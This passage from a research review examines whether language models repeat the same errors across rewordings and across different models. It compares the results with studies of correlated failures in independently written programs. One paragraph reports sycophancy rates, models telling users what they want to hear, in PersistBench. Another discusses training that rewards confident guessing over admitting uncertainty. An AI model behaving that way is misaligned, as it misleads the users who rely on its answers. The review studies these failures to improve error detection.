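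Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present the largest recent dataset of this kind in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and three automatic filters removed those that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in their answers came from the wording.

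When GPT-4.1 got a question wrong in its original wording, it also got every paraphrase wrong 55% of the time on TruthfulQA, 52% on GSM8K and 80% on SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts. These figures overstate how many errors a metamorphic test would miss, because the wrong answers may differ. For example, a model may give a different wrong date for each wording of a question, and comparing the answers would reveal the error. Refusals also count as wrong answers on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA.

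For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also report how often the number in the answer changed, which makes a closer estimate possible. Let r be the share of correct answers, m the chance that two wordings differ in correctness, and v the chance that they get different numbers. Both answers are correct with probability r − m/2, so both give the same wrong number with probability

1 − v − (r − m/2).

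Dividing this by 1 − r gives the share of wrong answers where the model gives the same wrong number when the question is reworded. For Qwen3 32B on GSM8K, r is 0.889, m is 0.09 and v is 0.11, so the result is 0.046/0.111, or 41%. The table gives this estimate for the six Qwen3 models without extended reasoning. The last column covers questions that a model missed in the original wording.

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong answers | Same wrong number under another wording | Missed under every paraphrase |
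|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 34% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| 8 billion | 13% | 42% | 45% |
| 14 billion | 11% | 41% | 53% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 41% | 54% |

Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of a question would miss about a quarter of the smallest model's errors and about two-fifths of the largest model's. As the models grow, wrong answers that change with the wording fall from about 30% of all answers to between 6% and 7%. Wrong answers that stay the same fall from 11% to about 5% at 4 billion parameters, then remain roughly level. This resembles what Tan and colleagues found by resampling, except that here the repeated errors fall at first.

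These estimates are rough, partly because rounding in the published figures could move the largest model's 41% by about seven points. The measures of disagreement may also pair a wording with itself, which would make all the estimates somewhat too high. Mistakes in the benchmark can distort the results in either direction, because a wrong reference answer makes a correct model appear to repeat an error, while a faulty paraphrase makes a stable model look unstable. The trend also doesn't hold on TruthfulQA, where the smallest Qwen3 model missed every paraphrase for 70% of the questions it had missed originally, and the largest for 64%.

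Newer models have had less testing. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models misuse what they remember about a user, includes a small test with 50 reworded samples. The rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was the same before and after rewording for both GPT-5.2 (52%) and Gemini 3 Pro (100%). Every Gemini 3 Pro failure therefore survived, but GPT-5.2 may have failed on different samples each time. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 1.7B scored the same on TruthfulQA under the original wording as under a majority vote over the paraphrases, yet the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. Sycophancy is also a failure of behaviour, and may not recur in the same way as factual errors.

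### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

The causes of self-consistent errors are still uncertain. Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they didn't test either explanation.

Misconceptions are the more intuitive explanation. If most of the texts a model was trained on make the same false claim, rewording the question shouldn't change its answer. Slocum and colleagues showed that repetition can have this effect when they implanted falsehoods in a model. But models don't reliably repeat every popular misconception. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 122 misconceptions about security and privacy, each in several wordings. Both models kept the same stance across wordings for only about 55% of the misconceptions, including cases where that stance was correct.

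Training may also reward confident guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better if it guesses. The same incentive could make the model repeat its guess. If it assigns a 40% probability to Sydney being Australia's capital and 35% to Canberra, it gets the highest expected score by answering "Sydney" every time. Comparing its answers would then not reveal its uncertainty.

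Some evidence fits this explanation. Simhi and colleagues found that models hallucinated with more certainty after further training as assistants. The most certain 20% or so of hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the assistant version. But assistant training does much more than reward guessing, so the comparison can't show that rewarding guesses caused the difference.

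Faghih and colleagues prompted seven models to reword SimpleQA questions before answering them, and present the method as a way to recover knowledge. The share of correct answers rose for six models, but the share of wrong answers also rose for six, as models refused less often. For Qwen3 8B, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and wrong ones from 48.3% to 76.3%.

### Asking another model

If different models repeat different errors, a second model could expose errors that rewording misses. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

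They used this to build a cross-model probe. The second model, called the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier looks for signs of error in the verifier's internal activations. The final score is

(1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe,

where λ sets the weight of the verifier. The verifier only has to read the answer once, whereas earlier methods of comparing two models need 10 to 20 extra answers.

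With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained on TriviaQA instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The method improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models on both sets of questions.

Much of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than a different one. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations scored 0.825 on that model's self-consistent SciQ errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. A probe on Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as the model under test, scored 0.869, and the best combination gave the smaller model's activations zero weight. This could help customers of commercial models, who can't see those models' activations but could run an open model as the verifier. They would still need labelled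 errors to train the probe.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Other measurements suggest that models share many more errors than the 9.6% implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

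Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture. If a tester pairs two leading models from different companies, their errors may therefore be less independent than the tester expects.

The 60% and 9.6% figures measure overlap differently. Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those where the second model was right. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors and a second model answers 50 of those questions correctly. If the second model gives the same wrong answer to 60% of the rest, the two share 30 errors. If it repeats only a third of those in all 15 samples, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' definition is 10%. Question format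 also affects overlap, since multiple-choice questions give every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, unlike open questions.

Tan and colleagues' figure is more relevant to a tester, because a correct answer from a second model also exposes the error. But the figure comes from one pair of models, both released in 2024, and the second was much larger than the first.

Using more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

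k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority answer was wrong on 280 items. Flagging every item on which the models disagreed would have caught 251 of these 280 errors, a recall of 90%. But it would also have flagged 430 of the 720 correct answers, giving a precision of only 37%, compared with 28% for flagging items at random. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.

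Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Even so, agreement among the three models provides little more evidence for a forecast than one model's answer does.

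*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a September 2026 study, compared models that grade text against a list of criteria. Ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built for such decisions, and using more expensive versions from each vendor did not change this. The study lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and conventions that the criteria left unstated, but its data can't separate them.

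### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer that most versions return. Some proponents also wanted to test programs by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. Both uses depend on the versions failing independently.

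Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote programs that use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

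Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Students at different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error. Two language models could therefore share an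 error even if they had no training data in common.

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

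Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

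Most of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains all three. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

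Changing the agent or the programming language didn't remove the overlap. The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these (58%) both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was still 55% for pairs written by different agents. If programs that fail on the same inputs also return the same wrong values, as the circle mistake would cause, a tester who compared a faulty program with one of the other 47 at random would see no difference in about a quarter of cases.

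In the other three-quarters, a second program would reveal the fault, so it is still worth having. Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in every group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. However, the experiment covers only one task, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program.

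In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests independently, they should fail about one test in common. Programs from different models shared failures far more often than independence would predict, and programs from the same model did so more often still. Some excess is likely even without a shared mistake, because some tests are harder than others, so Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

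A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the style of prompt. Metamorphic prompt testing, which varies the prompt but not the model, missed six of GPT-4's 24 faulty programs.

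Voting requires more independence among the programs than raising an alarm does, because a vote succeeds only if most of them are right, whereas a single dissenting program can reveal a fault. The 44% therefore doesn't translate directly into recall. But when Nogueira and colleagues examined the faulty code by hand, they found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.
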